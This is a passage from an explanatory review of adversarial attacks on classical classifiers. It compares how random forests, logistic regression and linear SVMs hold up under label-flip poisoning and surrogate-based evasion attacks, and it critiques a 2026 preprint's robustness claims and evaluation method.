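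Random forests have no gradient, so Demontis and colleagues tested them only with attacks computed on other classifiers, called surrogates. On the digit data, attacks from most surrogates fooled the forests with small changes. One tree compared a pixel with a threshold of 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An $L_2$ attack changes almost every pixel, so it is likely to cross such a threshold in most trees.

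The forests seemed much more robust on Drebin's Android apps, where the attacker could add at most 30 features. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to the small number of changes, which seldom affect every tree. But the attacker chose those features for their effect on another classifier, and the forest may depend on different ones. The forests also resisted poison computed on other models. The researchers knew of no poisoning attack designed for forests at the time, though Timber later provided one.

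### A comparison of three classifiers

*Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models*, a July 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, compares logistic regression, a linear SVM and a random forest of 100 trees. It uses MNIST, small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and news articles in four categories (AG News), with three runs per experiment and at most 15,000 training examples.

The poisoning tests changed the labels of 10% of the training examples, which were chosen either at random or because a surrogate classified them with high confidence. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

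| Dataset | Classifier | No attack | Random flips | Chosen flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | logistic regression | 91.3 | 87.4 | 84.4 |
| MNIST | linear SVM | 90.5 | 87.6 | 86.4 |
| MNIST | random forest | 94.3 | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | logistic regression | 35.6 | 32.4 | 32.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | linear SVM | 32.5 | 28.5 | 28.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | random forest | 41.1 | 40.9 | 37.0 |
| AG News | logistic regression | 88.4 | 79.6 | 80.8 |
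| AG News | linear SVM | 87.7 | 79.1 | 78.0 |
| AG News | random forest | 76.8 | 76.3 | 63.1 |

On MNIST, the forest lost 0.21 points under random flips and 3.90 under chosen flips. On AG News, it lost 0.52 and 13.68 points, respectively. The damage depends partly on the dataset, but on both datasets, as with SVMs, testing only random flips understates the danger.

The preprint recommends linear models where attackers can tamper with training data. AG News supports this, but on MNIST the forest lost the least under both attacks. The chosen flips weren't the worst possible either, since on AG News they did less harm to the logistic regression than random ones. (For the linear models under random flips, the preprint states losses up to 1.7 points smaller than its own accuracies imply.)

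For evasion, the preprint uses FGSM and projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several smaller steps and keeps the input within the budget. It attacks the two linear models directly, but attacks the forest only with adversarial images generated using a logistic regression. The next table gives the accuracy under whichever attack lowered it more.

| Dataset | $L_\infty$ budget | Logistic regression | Linear SVM | Random forest |
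|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 85.5 | 75.8 | 59.7 |
| MNIST | 0.02 | 77.3 | 54.3 | 57.5 |
| MNIST | 0.05 | 31.9 | 10.7 | 41.6 |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 28.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 23.9 | 7.3 | 41.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 40.3 |

The forest seems far more robust on CIFAR-10 and at the larger budgets on MNIST. The preprint credits it with a "high transferability buffer", citing its 28.75% accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.01. However, the preprint's table lists that accuracy at a budget of 0.1, and shows that the forest did worst of the three at 0.01.

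### What a failed transfer measures

The forest's figures depend on how well the logistic regression's gradient points towards the forest's thresholds. For example, raising a pixel from 0 to 0.003 changes the result of the tree that tests whether that pixel is above 0.002. If the surrogate's weights lead the attack to darken the pixel instead, the pixel stays at 0 and the tree's result doesn't change, whatever the budget.

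On CIFAR-10, the surrogate was a kind of model that misclassifies almost two thirds of the images even without an attack, so its gradient was probably a poor guide. In Kantchelian and colleagues' tests with exact attacks, which don't need a surrogate, a random forest was among the least robust of seven classifiers. The preprint states in its limitations that its result covers only this kind of transfer. It leaves attacks designed for models without gradients to future work, although Kantchelian and colleagues had published one ten years earlier.

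In contrast, 94% of the adversarial inputs computed on a surrogate logistic regression in *Foe for Fraud* (2025) also fooled a random forest that detects credit card fraud. Both models were trained on the same data, which favours the attacker. In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026), malware altered to fool a neural network at a budget of 0.01 evaded a random forest 18.9% of the time with FGSM and 16.0% with PGD. The study attributes PGD's lower rate to overfitting to the surrogate. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) also tests its random forest only with inputs computed on a neural network, so its results have the same limitation as the preprint's.

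Direct attacks can also give misleading results if they don't suit the model. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) tested XGBoost, a boosted-tree system, with an attack called ZOO, which estimates a gradient by making tiny changes to the input. Trees usually give the same answer after a tiny change, so ZOO had little effect and XGBoost got a near-perfect robustness score of 0.977. Square Attack, a random search that makes larger changes, fooled it easily. After the researchers trained XGBoost on examples from Square Attack, its score against ZOO fell to 0.928. Someone who used only ZOO would have concluded that this training had weakened the model.

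Accuracy under any one attack is only an upper limit on accuracy under the worst attack within the same budget. To compare two classifiers, a researcher should attack each with the strongest method known for its type, count an input as safe only if every attack on it fails, and, where a verifier exists, use it to find a lower limit. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) marks its purely gradient-based attack as not applicable to random forests and XGBoost, which is more informative than a figure from an unsuitable attack.

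By this rule, the preprint's evasion results support one ranking, that logistic regression is more robust than the forest on MNIST at a budget of 0.01. Gradient attacks are nearly exact on linear models, so the logistic regression's true accuracy at that budget is probably close to 85.5%. The forest's is at most 59.7%, since a direct attack could only lower that figure. At a budget of 0.1, the forest's 28.8% is also only an upper limit, so it can't show that the forest is more robust than the linear models.
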